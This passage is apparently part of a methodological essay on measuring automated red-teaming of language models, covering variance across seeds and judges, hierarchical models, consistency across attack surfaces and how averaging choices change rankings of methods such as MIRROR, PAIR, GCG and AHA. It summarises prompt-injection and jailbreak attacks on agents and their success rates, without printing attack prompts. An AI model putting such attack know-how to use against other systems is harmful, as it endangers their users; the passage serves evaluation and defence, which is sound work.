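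Run-to-run variation makes another of Shen and colleagues' results harder to interpret. A version of their method that stops before its final phase reached 71.4%, compared with 78.6% for the full method. But 78.6% was the best of the three full runs, and their mean was also 71.4%, so the final phase may add nothing by this measure. Shen and colleagues warn that the gap is therefore an upper bound on the final phase's contribution. When the method had to stop after its early probing, success under a more lenient rule fell from 97.6% to 28.6%, a drop far too large for chance to explain.

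Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) looked for the sources of randomness in attack success rates. They ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, against five open-weight models, using five random seeds and judging the results with two versions of the Llama Guard safety classifier. Changing only the seed usually moved the success rate by up to 20 points, and by 50 in one set-up, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

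They also had the judge assess each successful attack ten times and counted it only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) was zero. The judge's inconsistency had therefore caused it.

Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single verdicts overstate success goes too far as a general rule, because requiring a response to pass all ten checks is much stricter than averaging out the noise. If a judge correctly marks a harmful response 90% of the time, the response passes all ten checks only 35% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise without rejecting so many real successes.

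The precision of their figures is also hard to assess. They attribute the 50-point swing partly to an evaluation set of 10 prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, but in their appendix they base the confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts and five seeds. At a success rate of 50%, 5,000 independent results would give an interval of about 1.4 points either way, while ten prompts with five seeds would give about 13, and probably more because five runs of the same prompt are not independent.

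Setting the temperature to zero may not remove randomness from the responses of commercial services. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate between responses was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

### When runs aren't independent

Erdem's study had far more repetitions. Four AI models, all given the same instructions, each made 100 attempts to break into an ordinary server that Erdem had deliberately made vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of the server's services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25.

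The formula for the standard error doesn't account for service failures during testing, which affected Claude's result. Its attack on the server's database succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. The model hadn't changed, but Anthropic's service was overloaded, and errors cut 39 of the runs short. An early draft of the study counted those errors as safety refusals.

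If the first 50 runs had been on one surface and the last 50 on another, a tester would have found a highly significant 30-point difference that neither surface caused. More runs would not have helped. Mixing runs from all surfaces in random order solves this, because an outage or a silent model update then affects every surface about equally.

Results within a run can also depend on each other. In 92 of the 100 runs, Claude broke into either all three services or none. Counting each service separately gives 193 successes out of 300, or 64%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Treating the run as the unit raises the standard error to 4.6 points, because the 300 results contain little more information than the 100 runs. Similarly, when a red-teaming method makes several attempts at each goal, the tester should count goals, not attempts, when calculating the uncertainty.

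Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as 50% versus 19%, about 80% of the time. Medium differences need closer to 100 runs. A comparison of surfaces would need these numbers of runs in every cell.

### A distribution instead of one rate

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues propose measuring a success rate for each attack. They generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. Many had success rates near zero, while others worked much more reliably. They suggest describing the distribution of success rates with a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves for values between 0 and 1.

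Two methods with the same average success rate can distribute that success very differently across their attacks. One might produce attacks that all work occasionally, and the other a few attacks that nearly always work. Freenor and colleagues argue that the second kind is easier to discover when an attacker can repeat each attack. On a single surface, the distribution of per-attack success rates separates differences between attacks from chance variation between attempts, while the average combines the two.

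Testing one method on one surface this way takes 19,200 queries. A tester who only wants the average success rate can usually estimate it more precisely by using those queries to try more goals, with fewer attempts at each. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of all goals and 50% of the time on the other half. One attempt at each of 100 goals estimates the 30% average with a standard error of 4.6 points. Ten attempts at each of 10 goals use the same number of queries, but the standard error is 7.5 points because a sample of only 10 goals may not be typical of the full set.

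### Hierarchical models

Testing cells two at a time becomes clumsy with six methods, several surfaces and repeated attempts. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, estimates everything together. For red teaming, a basic version would be

log-odds of success = overall level + method effect + surface effect + method-by-surface effect

The method effect is how strong a method is in general, and the surface effect is how easy a surface is for all methods. The method-by-surface effect is any remaining difference, such as a method doing much worse on images than expected from its general strength and the difficulty of images. An evaluator can also add a term for each goal, so that repeated attempts at an easy goal don't count as independent evidence.

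The two shared surfaces in the MIRROR comparison illustrate the last effect. Moving from poisoned text to direct queries roughly halves MIRROR's odds of success, from 0.89 to 0.45, but cuts open-loop prompting's odds to less than a fifth, from 1.70 to 0.32. A model with only method and surface effects would multiply both methods' odds by the same factor. The two factors differ by 2.3 standard errors on the log-odds scale, close to the earlier result in percentage points.

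Hierarchical models also adjust the estimate for each cell. They pull it towards the average of similar cells, and pull harder when the cell has few goals or when the cells seem to differ little. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simplified version that uses percentages, the weight on a cell's own result is

variance between surfaces ÷ (variance between surfaces + the cell's chance variance)

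For MIRROR's image result, the weight is 838 ÷ (838 + 73), or 0.92, so the estimate moves from 76% to about 75%. For the weak method with 2, 3 and 5 successes out of 25, the estimated variance between surfaces is zero, so the weights are zero and all three estimates move to the mean of 13%. Pooling changes the estimates little when the surfaces clearly differ, and removes most of the apparent variation when there is no good evidence that they do.

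*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each effect, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. Luettgau and colleagues say that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 results per group, whereas their rule of thumb for t-tests is at least 20 to 30. Needing fewer results would save money, because a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. The *HiBayES* software works with logs from Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations.

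Keller and colleagues recommend similar statistical models. NIST illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, where the statistical models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. They also showed differences that the averages hid. The language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while the argument questions were more alike in difficulty but were answered less consistently. Two attack surfaces with the same success rate could differ in the same way.

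The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of surface effects. Partial pooling helps with small cells but can't make up for a small number of surfaces. With only four surfaces, the prior for the variation between them may largely determine the answer, so an analyst should try several priors and report the results for each. A model will also produce an estimate for a cell nobody tested, such as Toolflip on images. That estimate would depend entirely on how other methods behaved, and it should never appear in the table as a measured result.

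## What low variation shows and does not show

Low variation suggests that, within the budget allowed, a method's success did not depend heavily on which of the tested surfaces it attacked. MIRROR's CV of 0.29 is evidence of this for poisoned text and direct queries. It does not show how strong the method is, or how it would do on another surface or target.

Low variation is still useful to know about when a tester doesn't know where a system is weak. Suppose method G achieves 45% of attack goals on each of four surfaces, while method S achieves 90% on two of them and none on the other two. Both average 45%. A tester who has time to try only five goals on one surface picks the surface at random. If the goals are independent, the tester has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure with G (1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.95). With S, the chance is about 50%, because the tester will almost always find a failure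 on two of the surfaces and never on the other two.

G does better because the tester needs only one failure to know there is a problem. A tester who wanted as many failures as possible would have no reason to prefer G, since both methods achieve 2.25 of the five goals on average. A tester who already knew which surfaces S handles well would choose S.

Failed attacks are also easier to interpret when a method performs evenly across attack surfaces. TAP achieved none of its 100 direct-query goals, which on its own might have suggested that the target was secure. MIRROR achieved 31 of the same 100, so TAP's zero mostly reflected its own limits. A tester who can run only one method has no second result to compare, and if that method performs much worse on some channels, those channels will look safer than they are.

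Low variation can also arise for reasons that do the method no credit, and each of them needs its own check.

### A method that is weak everywhere

In this invented table, method E has the lower CV, but method F beats it on every surface.

| Method | User message | Retrieved text | Image | Tool description | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7% | 10% | 13% | 10% | 10% | 0.24 |
| F | 70% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 45% | 0.46 |

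Reporting the separate rates and the mean beside the CV is enough to show this. Evaluators should also send the plain request through each surface without an attack. If the plain request succeeds 9% of the time, E adds almost nothing.

In the MIRROR comparison, PAIR, TAP and prior sampling all worked from a fixed pool of known attacks. Singh and colleagues found that 73% to 84% of the poisoned-text attacks these methods produced were exact copies of attacks already in the benchmark, so they recalculated the poisoned-text success rates without the copies. The CVs below are calculated from the published rates for poisoned text and direct queries, with the same direct-query rates used before and after the copies are removed.

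| Method | Poisoned text | Poisoned text, copies removed | Direct query | CV before | CV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 47% | 47% | 31% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Open-loop prompting | 63% | 63% | 24% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Prior sampling | 58% | 9% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| PAIR | 77% | 7% | 3% | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| GCG | 79% | 79% | 1% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| TAP | 72% | 6% | 0% | 1.41 | 1.41 |

PAIR's CV falls from 1.31 to 0.57 only because PAIR has become weaker on the surface where it had done well, and its mean falls from 40% to 5%. PAIR and prior sampling now both look steadier than open-loop prompting, although open-loop prompting's mean is almost nine times PAIR's and three times prior sampling's. The remaining gap between PAIR's 7% and 3% is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it. TAP's CV stays at its maximum because its direct-query rate is still zero.

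Whether to remove the copies depends on what the result will be used for. The 77% figure is the better measure of how exposed an unpatched target is, because an attacker has no reason to avoid a known attack that works. The 7% that remains without the copies is closer to what PAIR offers a team that already has the benchmark and wants to learn something new.

The check for copies catches only exact matches, so a reworded copy counts as new. MIRROR also takes ideas from the store of earlier attacks, so its 47% success rate is an upper limit for attacks that are new in more than wording.

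### Weak targets and generous budgets

Suppose a method achieves 95%, 97%, 96% and 98% of its goals on four surfaces, for a CV of 0.01. If plain requests achieve 92%, 95%, 90% and 94% on the same surfaces, the target is so weak that almost anything works, and the low CV is little evidence that the method itself is consistent. Against a better-defended target, the same method might achieve 60%, 45%, 20% and 5%, for a CV of 0.76.

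The remedy is to also run the method against reference targets. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, to measure how often the method finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the method's success rate on them.

That rate alone is not enough. As Kaur's earlier calculation showed, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the method succeeds almost as often against an acceptable target as against an unacceptable one. A method might separate good systems from bad ones in chat but not with images, so a comparison across surfaces needs both reference targets on every surface.

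Easy cases can also hide differences between methods. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained against other models as they learned to resist it. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, so a test using only those would not have shown that GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

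A large query budget lowers variation much as a weak target does. In the earlier hypothetical example, allowing 50 attempts per goal cut a method's CV from 0.92 to 0.05.

Evaluators can log the attempt on which each goal first succeeded to show whether one surface takes more attempts than another. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success in chat and a 6% chance by email, the success rates after 50 attempts are almost 100% in chat and about 95% by email. But half of the chat goals succeed by the second attempt, while it takes twelve attempts for half of the email goals to succeed. Publishing the rates after one, five and 50 attempts would show this difference.

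Query counts add information even when success rates already differ. On the orchestrator, MIRROR had a 97% success rate and used 1.00 queries to the target per success, while Toolflip had an 86% success rate and used 2.08 queries per success, about twice as many.

### Surfaces that are nearly copies

Suppose a tester plants attacks in web pages, PDFs, emails and calendar entries, and the target converts all four to plain text before reading them. The success rates are 58%, 60%, 61% and 61%, for a CV of 0.02. Because the target reads plain text in every case, these are close to four measurements of the same attack surface.

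Comparing which goals succeeded on each surface helps show whether the successes overlap. If the success rate is 60% on each of four surfaces and the results are independent, about 97% of the goals would succeed on at least one surface (1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97). If the actual figure is 63%, nearly the same goals succeeded on every surface. Maple and colleagues propose this measure, called union coverage, for variants of a single attack. A figure well above the best variant's success rate means that the variants succeed on different requests.

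Some overlap is normal, because an easy goal tends to be easy on every surface. High overlap is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the surfaces are copies of each other. A more convincing test is to add a defence that should block only one channel, such as a filter on incoming email, and see whether the rates on the other surfaces change.

Kaur uses a standard formula, the design effect, for benchmark prompts written from shared templates. It applies here too if each goal is treated as a cluster of m results, one per surface, with correlation ρ between them:

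design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four surfaces and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 3.7. Testing 100 goals on all four surfaces gives 400 results, but for estimating the average success rate they provide only about as much information as 108 independent results (400 ÷ 3.7). With a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent would be about 308. Kaur notes that the formula is an approximation, but it gives a reasonable idea of how little information three nearly identical surfaces add.

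### One generalist or a set of specialists

The published MIRROR table compares a generalist method with single methods, most of which were never meant to cover all four surfaces. A team could instead use a different method for each surface. The best methods other than MIRROR are GCG for poisoned text, text overlay for images, open-loop prompting for direct queries and Toolflip for the orchestrator. Singh and colleagues did not report the second row below, which is calculated from their published rates.

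| | Poisoned text | Image | Direct query | Orchestrator | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 47% | 76% | 31% | 97% | 63% | 0.47 |
| Best other method on each surface | 79% | 52% | 24% | 86% | 60% | 0.47 |

The set matches MIRROR's CV and comes within three points of its mean. Copying doesn't explain the result, since GCG's rate on poisoned text was still 79% without the copies. MIRROR does better on three of the four surfaces, but its low published CV is no reason to prefer it to the set.

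This comparison overstates how well the set performs, because each method in it was chosen after the results were known. Some of them probably came out best by luck. If five methods all had a true success rate of 70% and each tried 100 goals independently, the highest of the five measured rates would average about 75%.

More importantly, a real team has to choose its methods in advance. A team that picked PAIR for both text surfaces would have had success rates of 77%, 52%, 3% and 86%, with a mean of 54.5% and a CV of 0.68. A fair test would choose the set of methods using half of the goals and measure its success on the other half.

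One argument for a generalist like MIRROR is that it spares the team from choosing a specialist for each channel. The team has only one system to install, update and monitor, and doesn't have to choose again when the product changes. This matters less to a company with one product and a settled list of surfaces, which can choose its specialists once, than to a company that tests many different systems and would have to choose again for each. The choice mattered most on direct queries, where the five alternatives to MIRROR ranged from 0% to 24%.

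### Other targets, defences and later models

A row of success rates shows how a method performs against one target. Singh and colleagues also ran a smaller test on CyberRAG, an assistant that helps security staff sort through alerts. It reads logs, emails and tickets together with retrieved reports, and must answer in a strict format. The baselines did better than MIRROR in this test.

Singh and colleagues say this happened because MIRROR's store of earlier attacks suited this target poorly and the simulator it uses to try out attacks imitated the target badly. Both explanations are plausible, but the target also differed from GeneralRAG in subject matter, answer format and document handling. They leave testing MIRROR's components one at a time to future work.

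The test also had only nine cases on poisoned text and 28 on direct queries. Four successes in nine cases would have a 95% Wilson interval from 19% to 73%. The test is too small to establish that MIRROR is worse on targets of this kind, but it does show that a first place on GeneralRAG may not carry over. It had no image or orchestrator cases, so it provides no four-surface CV to compare with 0.47.

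The gap between surfaces can also change with the target. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated method called AHA against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running several models. On cases from DTap, AHA's average success rate against Claude Code running Kimi-K2.6 was 35.7% for direct attacks and 32.0% for indirect ones, a CV of 0.08. Against Codex running the same model, the averages were 71.4% and 44.6%, a CV of 0.33.

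Based on the Claude Code result alone, AHA looks very even across channels. With about 50 cases per channel, chance could account for much of the difference between the two CVs. The figures are therefore a good reason not to rely on one target, but they don't reliably measure how much targets matter.

Defences cause a similar problem, because they rarely reduce attack success equally across channels. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that reduced success through tool output but not through tool descriptions. A method that had succeeded equally often through both channels would no longer do so once such a defence was added.

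Singh and colleagues simulated a simple defence by making the target refuse any prompt that exactly matched a known attack. With 10,000 known attacks blocked, 93% to 97% of the attacks from PAIR and TAP duplicated others from the same run, while MIRROR kept producing different ones. The test favoured MIRROR, which already has a filter that rejects exact matches. A defence that recognised paraphrases would be a harder test.

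A method's success rate can fall over time because developers train new models on the attacks that broke the old ones. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red afresh against OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3 onwards, using scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Its success rate fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The fall therefore partly reflects training against this attacker, and a different method might succeed more often.

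The CV could miss a decline like this completely, because it stays the same when every rate falls in the same proportion.

### Withholding surfaces, targets and goals

Developers tune a method on the surfaces they plan to report, which removes the worst failures there. Low variation is more convincing when developers finalize the method before running it on surfaces they did not use to develop it.

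Testing whether a method works on new surfaces requires withholding whole surfaces, not just new goals on a familiar one. Wallace and colleagues made a stricter split of this kind when they trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. They held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. In tests on held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. They measured a target's robustness, but the same kind of split would work for a red-teaming method. Its developers could, for example, tune it on text and tools and keep images for the final test.

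With only four surfaces, holding one back gives a single result on an unseen surface, and that surface may be unusually easy. The developers could build the method four times, holding back a different surface each time. This multiplies the development work, and in later rounds the held-back surface is only truly unseen if nobody carries over lessons from earlier rounds.

Withholding targets is easier, because there are many models to choose from. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a method that learns by trial and error which attack instructions to combine. The experiment trained it on one of two older open models and tested it on the other without retraining:

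| Trained on | Tested on | Success rate | WildTeaming, an existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 25.4% | 8.8% |

These results are for the more aggressive of two versions. On Mistral-7B, it kept 98% of the success rate of a version trained on that model, so by that measure it transferred almost perfectly. It also beat WildTeaming on both unseen models. Despite this good transfer, its results were uneven, with a success rate more than twice as high on one of those models as on the other.

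The variety of targets used in training also seems to matter. Wallace and colleagues report, without giving figures, that an attacker trained against an unchanging defending model did well against that model but worse against others. They also trained an attacker against each of nine fixed models and tried its successful attacks on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

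*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) withholds attack goals and measures success differently at test time than in training. Changing the judge is a useful precaution because a method trained against a single judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. If the judge is lenient on every surface, the method will look strong and its results will seem to vary little across surfaces. Kaur similarly recommends publishing the success rate on attack families that were held back from the evaluation.

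Evaluators can also withhold defences. They would freeze the method, add a defence it has not been run against, and measure its success rate twice. Replaying the old attacks unchanged shows how much the defence blocks immediately. Giving the method a fixed budget to generate new attacks shows how well it adapts. Suppose replayed attacks succeed 5% of the time on each of two surfaces, while new ones succeed 40% of the time on the first and 6% on the second. The defence would look equally effective on both surfaces in the replay, even though it protects the first only against old attacks.

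Wallace and colleagues report both kinds of result for GPT-5.6. When they replayed human-written attacks from the public competition, the only apparent success turned out to be a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, with access to the model, it still succeeded occasionally. Both rates are low, but the second is better evidence of robustness because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the model's responses.

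### A frozen test

Mao and colleagues designed their evaluation of AHA along these lines. AHA searches for weaknesses in an agent and records why each attack worked, under what condition, and what evidence would refute that explanation. They compared it with five other automated methods, which store things like successful attacks, strategies or attack programs.

Mao and colleagues split the cases in three benchmarks into a discovery set and a held-out set. AgentHazard uses direct messages, AgentDyn uses content planted in tool responses, and DTap uses both. File permissions hid the held-out cases from AHA during its search. The researchers then froze what each method had learned and allowed it one attack on each of 244 held-out cases, with no retries or feedback, so a large test-time budget can't explain the results.

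Averaged over three models, two agents and three benchmarks, AHA succeeded 47.0% of the time. The best of the five rival methods succeeded 32.8% of the time, although it used more queries during its search. The rivals were fairly weak baselines, since the benchmarks' own attacks, replayed unchanged, beat all five. Those attacks succeeded about 37% of the time when the published rates are averaged in the same way, and on DTap they also slightly beat AHA. They had the advantage of being written for these cases, but a new method should still beat them.

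Part of AHA's lead also came from the model that ran it. AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rivals mostly generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen against Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On AgentHazard, AHA's success rate fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, level with the best rival. It still led the four rivals in that comparison by about 11 points on AgentDyn and one point on DTap.

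The difference between discovery and held-out success is the most useful result for judging variation. The table shows AHA's rates against Claude Code running three models. The CVs across the three benchmarks use the unrounded published rates.

| Model and stage | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, discovery | 74% | 41% | 52% | 0.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, held-out | 76% | 20% | 47% | 0.59 |
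| Kimi-K2.6, discovery | 66% | 44% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Kimi-K2.6, held-out | 71% | 18% | 37% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discovery | 78% | 58% | 76% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, held-out | 86% | 38% | 59% | 0.40 |

AHA's results varied much less across benchmarks during discovery than on the held-out cases. With Codex, the CV also rose for two of the three models and stayed about the same for the third. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and judges as well as their channels, so these CVs don't isolate the effect of the surface. AHA also chose which discovery cases to attack, which may have raised its discovery rates on the harder benchmarks. But developers who report results from their own tuning runs can often choose their cases too.

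Discovery success can also understate the value of a method's parts. AHA includes a critic that periodically reviews AHA's explanations. In the AgentHazard test with MiniMax-M2.7 and Claude Code, removing the critic lowered discovery success only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered held-out success by 17.8 points.

Mao and colleagues then tested AHA's explanations outside the settings where it had developed them. Explanations found on one model and used on another were on average 88% as successful as those found on the target model itself, but results varied widely. Explanations from DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 86.7% of the time on MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 75.6% for MiniMax's own. Explanations from MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded only 43.3% of the time on Kimi-K2.6, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own. Moving explanations between Claude Code and Codex lowered their success rate by six to nine percentage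 points on average.

Success rates were less predictable when explanations moved between benchmarks. Explanations from AgentDyn, which has only indirect attacks, did about equally well on both of DTap's channels, succeeding 42.6% of the time for direct attacks and 41.8% for indirect ones. Explanations from AgentHazard, which has only direct attacks, succeeded 49.6% of the time on DTap's direct channel and 28.1% on its indirect one. Explanations from DTap, the only one of the three benchmarks with both kinds of attack, succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard and 7.7% on AgentDyn.

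## Averaging success rates over surfaces

A tester comparing several methods usually wants one number for each, and the obvious choice is an average over surfaces. There are two common ways to calculate it. The pooled average, or micro-average, divides the number of goals achieved on all surfaces by the total number of goals. The equal average, or macro-average, is the unweighted mean of the surfaces' success rates.

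In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, MIRROR achieved 47 of 100 goals on poisoned text, 19 of 25 on images, 31 of 100 on direct queries and 97 of 100 on the orchestrator:

pooled average = (47 + 19 + 31 + 97) ÷ 325 = 59.7%

equal average = (47% + 76% + 31% + 97%) ÷ 4 = 62.75%

The pooled figure is the chance that MIRROR achieves a goal drawn at random from all 325. The equal figure is the chance that it achieves a goal drawn at random from a randomly chosen surface. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for test data that comes in groups. In its example, a model is right on 90% of a group of 10 cases and 80% of a group of 90, so its equal average is 85% and its pooled average is 81%.

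The three-point gap between MIRROR's averages comes from weighting rather than sampling error, because both averages use the same results. Images make up 25 of the 325 goals, which gives them 7.7% of the weight in the pooled average, compared with 25% in the equally weighted one. A surface may have few goals only because it was expensive to test, which is a poor reason to give it less weight.

Published benchmarks follow both conventions. *CIBER* (2026), which tests agents that run code, pools its results, so scenarios with more samples have more influence. *WeClawArena* (2026), which tests agents working for different users, calculates a rate for each kind of attack and gives each rate equal weight in the average. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) has the same number of cases in each of its nine configurations, so the two averages are identical. Using equal numbers of cases is the simplest solution for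 anyone still designing a test.

*Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation that draws on several datasets, reports both the pooled average and the equal average, and treats a large gap between them as a sign of uneven results worth examining. A small gap is less informative, because the two averages can match even when results are uneven. If a method achieves 10 of 100 goals on one surface and 90 of 100 on another, both averages are 50%.

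Neither average corrects for differences in how surfaces define success. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) scored the same two models on the same questions in two ways. Gemma-4 got 45.7% when a program extracted answers from its text and 86.6% when the scorer compared the probabilities it gave to each option, while Qwen3.6 got 85.9% and 59.2%. An average over tasks with different scoring rules therefore depends partly on which rule each task uses. MIRROR's 62.75% average has this problem because its highest rate comes from the only surface where a program checked tool decisions. The equally weighted average over the other three surfaces, where a language model judged success, is 51.3%.

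### How pooling can reverse a ranking

Suppose two methods each make 200 attempts, every one at a different goal. All the figures are invented.

| Method | Surface X | Surface Y | Pooled | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | 50% |
| B | 126 of 180 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 128 of 200 (64%) | 40% |

A is better on both surfaces, yet B's pooled rate is more than twice as high. X is much easier to attack than Y, and B made 90% of its attempts on X, while A made only 10% of its attempts there. If A had divided its attempts as B did, it would have achieved about 148 goals, or 74%.

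Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives language models a version about university admissions, in which one department admits a lower share of applicants overall but a higher share of both science and humanities applicants. The correct answer is to compare the departments within each group, because they may receive different proportions of science and humanities applicants.

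In red teaming, the mixture of surfaces can differ because the method chooses it. An automated attacker that may pick its own surface will tend to return to one where it has already succeeded, so finding the easy surface raises its pooled rate. Pooling is appropriate if the tool is supposed to decide where to attack and the tester only wants as many failures as possible from 200 attempts. By that measure B did better, finding 128 failures to A's 52, but those totals don't show that B is the stronger attacker on any surface.

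The reversal can't happen if both methods have the same weights. Let w be the weight of surface X and 1 − w the weight of surface Y:

A's average = 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w

B's average = 70w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 60w

A leads by 10 points whatever w is. More generally, a method that leads on every surface also leads in any average that weights the surfaces the same way for all methods. The weights are automatically the same if every method gets the same number of goals on each surface, even if that number differs between surfaces.

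An apparent reversal may also come from a fault in the data. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examines methods for tracing the cause of failures in software built from many small services. One method, CIRCA, led another, CausalRCA, on the pooled results but trailed it by 18.4 points on one subset. Fifty of the data files in that subset contained a duplicated column. Removing the duplicate put CIRCA ahead there by 5.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

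### Weights are a judgement about exposure and harm

Pooled and equal averages are both weighted averages, which multiply each surface's success rate by a weight and add the results. The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, since it treats every surface as equally important.

On the two surfaces that MIRROR shares with the text methods, the choice of weights decides which method comes first. These are the weighted averages for the three methods that can lead, calculated from the published rates:

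| Weight on poisoned text | Weight on direct queries | MIRROR | Open-loop prompting | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **31%** | 24% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | **34%** | 32% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% | **43.5%** | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 44% | 55% | **63%** |
| 1 | 0 | 47% | 63% | **79%** |

If w is the weight on poisoned text, MIRROR's average is 31 + 16w, open-loop prompting's is 24 + 39w, and GCG's is 1 + 78w. MIRROR has the highest average when w is below about 0.30, open-loop prompting when w is between about 0.30 and 0.59, and GCG when w is above about 0.59. PAIR, TAP and prior sampling don't have the highest average at any weight.

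One way to choose the weights is to multiply how often attackers are likely to use each surface by how much a successful attack there would cost. Suppose a company expects four attacks through users' messages for every one through a poisoned document. If a success costs the same either way, poisoned text gets a weight of 0.2 and MIRROR comes first. If a success through a document costs five times as much, the weight is

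(0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.56

and open-loop prompting comes first. At ten times the cost, the weight is 0.71 and GCG comes first. Few companies could say with any confidence whether the right multiple is five or ten. The estimate of exposure is also unstable, because attackers may move to whichever surface turns out to be weak.

Evaluators should therefore publish the average under their preferred weights and the weights at which a different method takes the lead. Readers can then see whether a disagreement about exposure or cost affects the decision. One sentence is enough to report these weights for two surfaces. If there are more, evaluators could vary one weight at a time, keep the others in proportion, and report each value at which the leading method changes.

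These points also carry sampling uncertainty. The first depends on MIRROR's seven-point lead on direct queries, which has a standard error of about six points. With the lead on poisoned text held fixed, MIRROR would stop leading at a weight of about 0.04, rather than 0.30, if its true lead on direct queries were one standard error smaller, and at about 0.45 if it were one standard error larger, so a company with a weight of 0.2 has only weak evidence that MIRROR is the better choice.

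### What to do with missing cells

A method that ran on only some surfaces can't have an ordinary average over all of them. The rule for inapplicable surfaces, which evaluators should settle before testing, can determine the winner. In the MIRROR comparison, three reasonable rules give three different winners:

| Method | Average over the surfaces it ran on | Missing surfaces count as zero | Average over poisoned text and direct queries |
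|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 62.75% | **62.75%** | 39% |
| Open-loop prompting | 43.5% | 21.75% | **43.5%** |
| GCG | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Toolflip | **86%** | 21.5% | none |
| Text overlay | 52% | 13% | none |

Dropping the missing cells usually favours specialists, because each is averaged only where it was designed to work. Toolflip comes first under this rule, although MIRROR beat it 97% to 86% on the only surface where Toolflip ran. Dropping cells can also favour a generalist. MIRROR's average includes its two best surfaces, images and the orchestrator, where the text methods have no results. That is why it leads open-loop prompting by 19 points in the first column but trails by 4.5 in the last. *WeClawArena* also averages each model only over the kinds of attack where that model has judged results, so empty cells could distort its figures in the same way.

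Counting missing cells as zero favours generalist methods. It widens MIRROR's lead over the next method to 41 points, and much of that gap comes from tests nobody ran. A zero is fair only if the cell is missing because the method can't run on that surface.

Comparing methods only on shared surfaces avoids both distortions but discards data. Here it drops 125 of MIRROR's 325 results and leaves Toolflip and text overlay without a score. Comparing each pair of methods on the surfaces they share would keep more data, but the results might not form a ranking, because method A could beat B on one surface, B could beat C on another, and C could beat A on a third.

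Some evaluators fill empty cells with an estimate. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning on tabular data, does this for some missing results. Several of its alternative summaries rank the models differently because very poor filled-in results affect them less.

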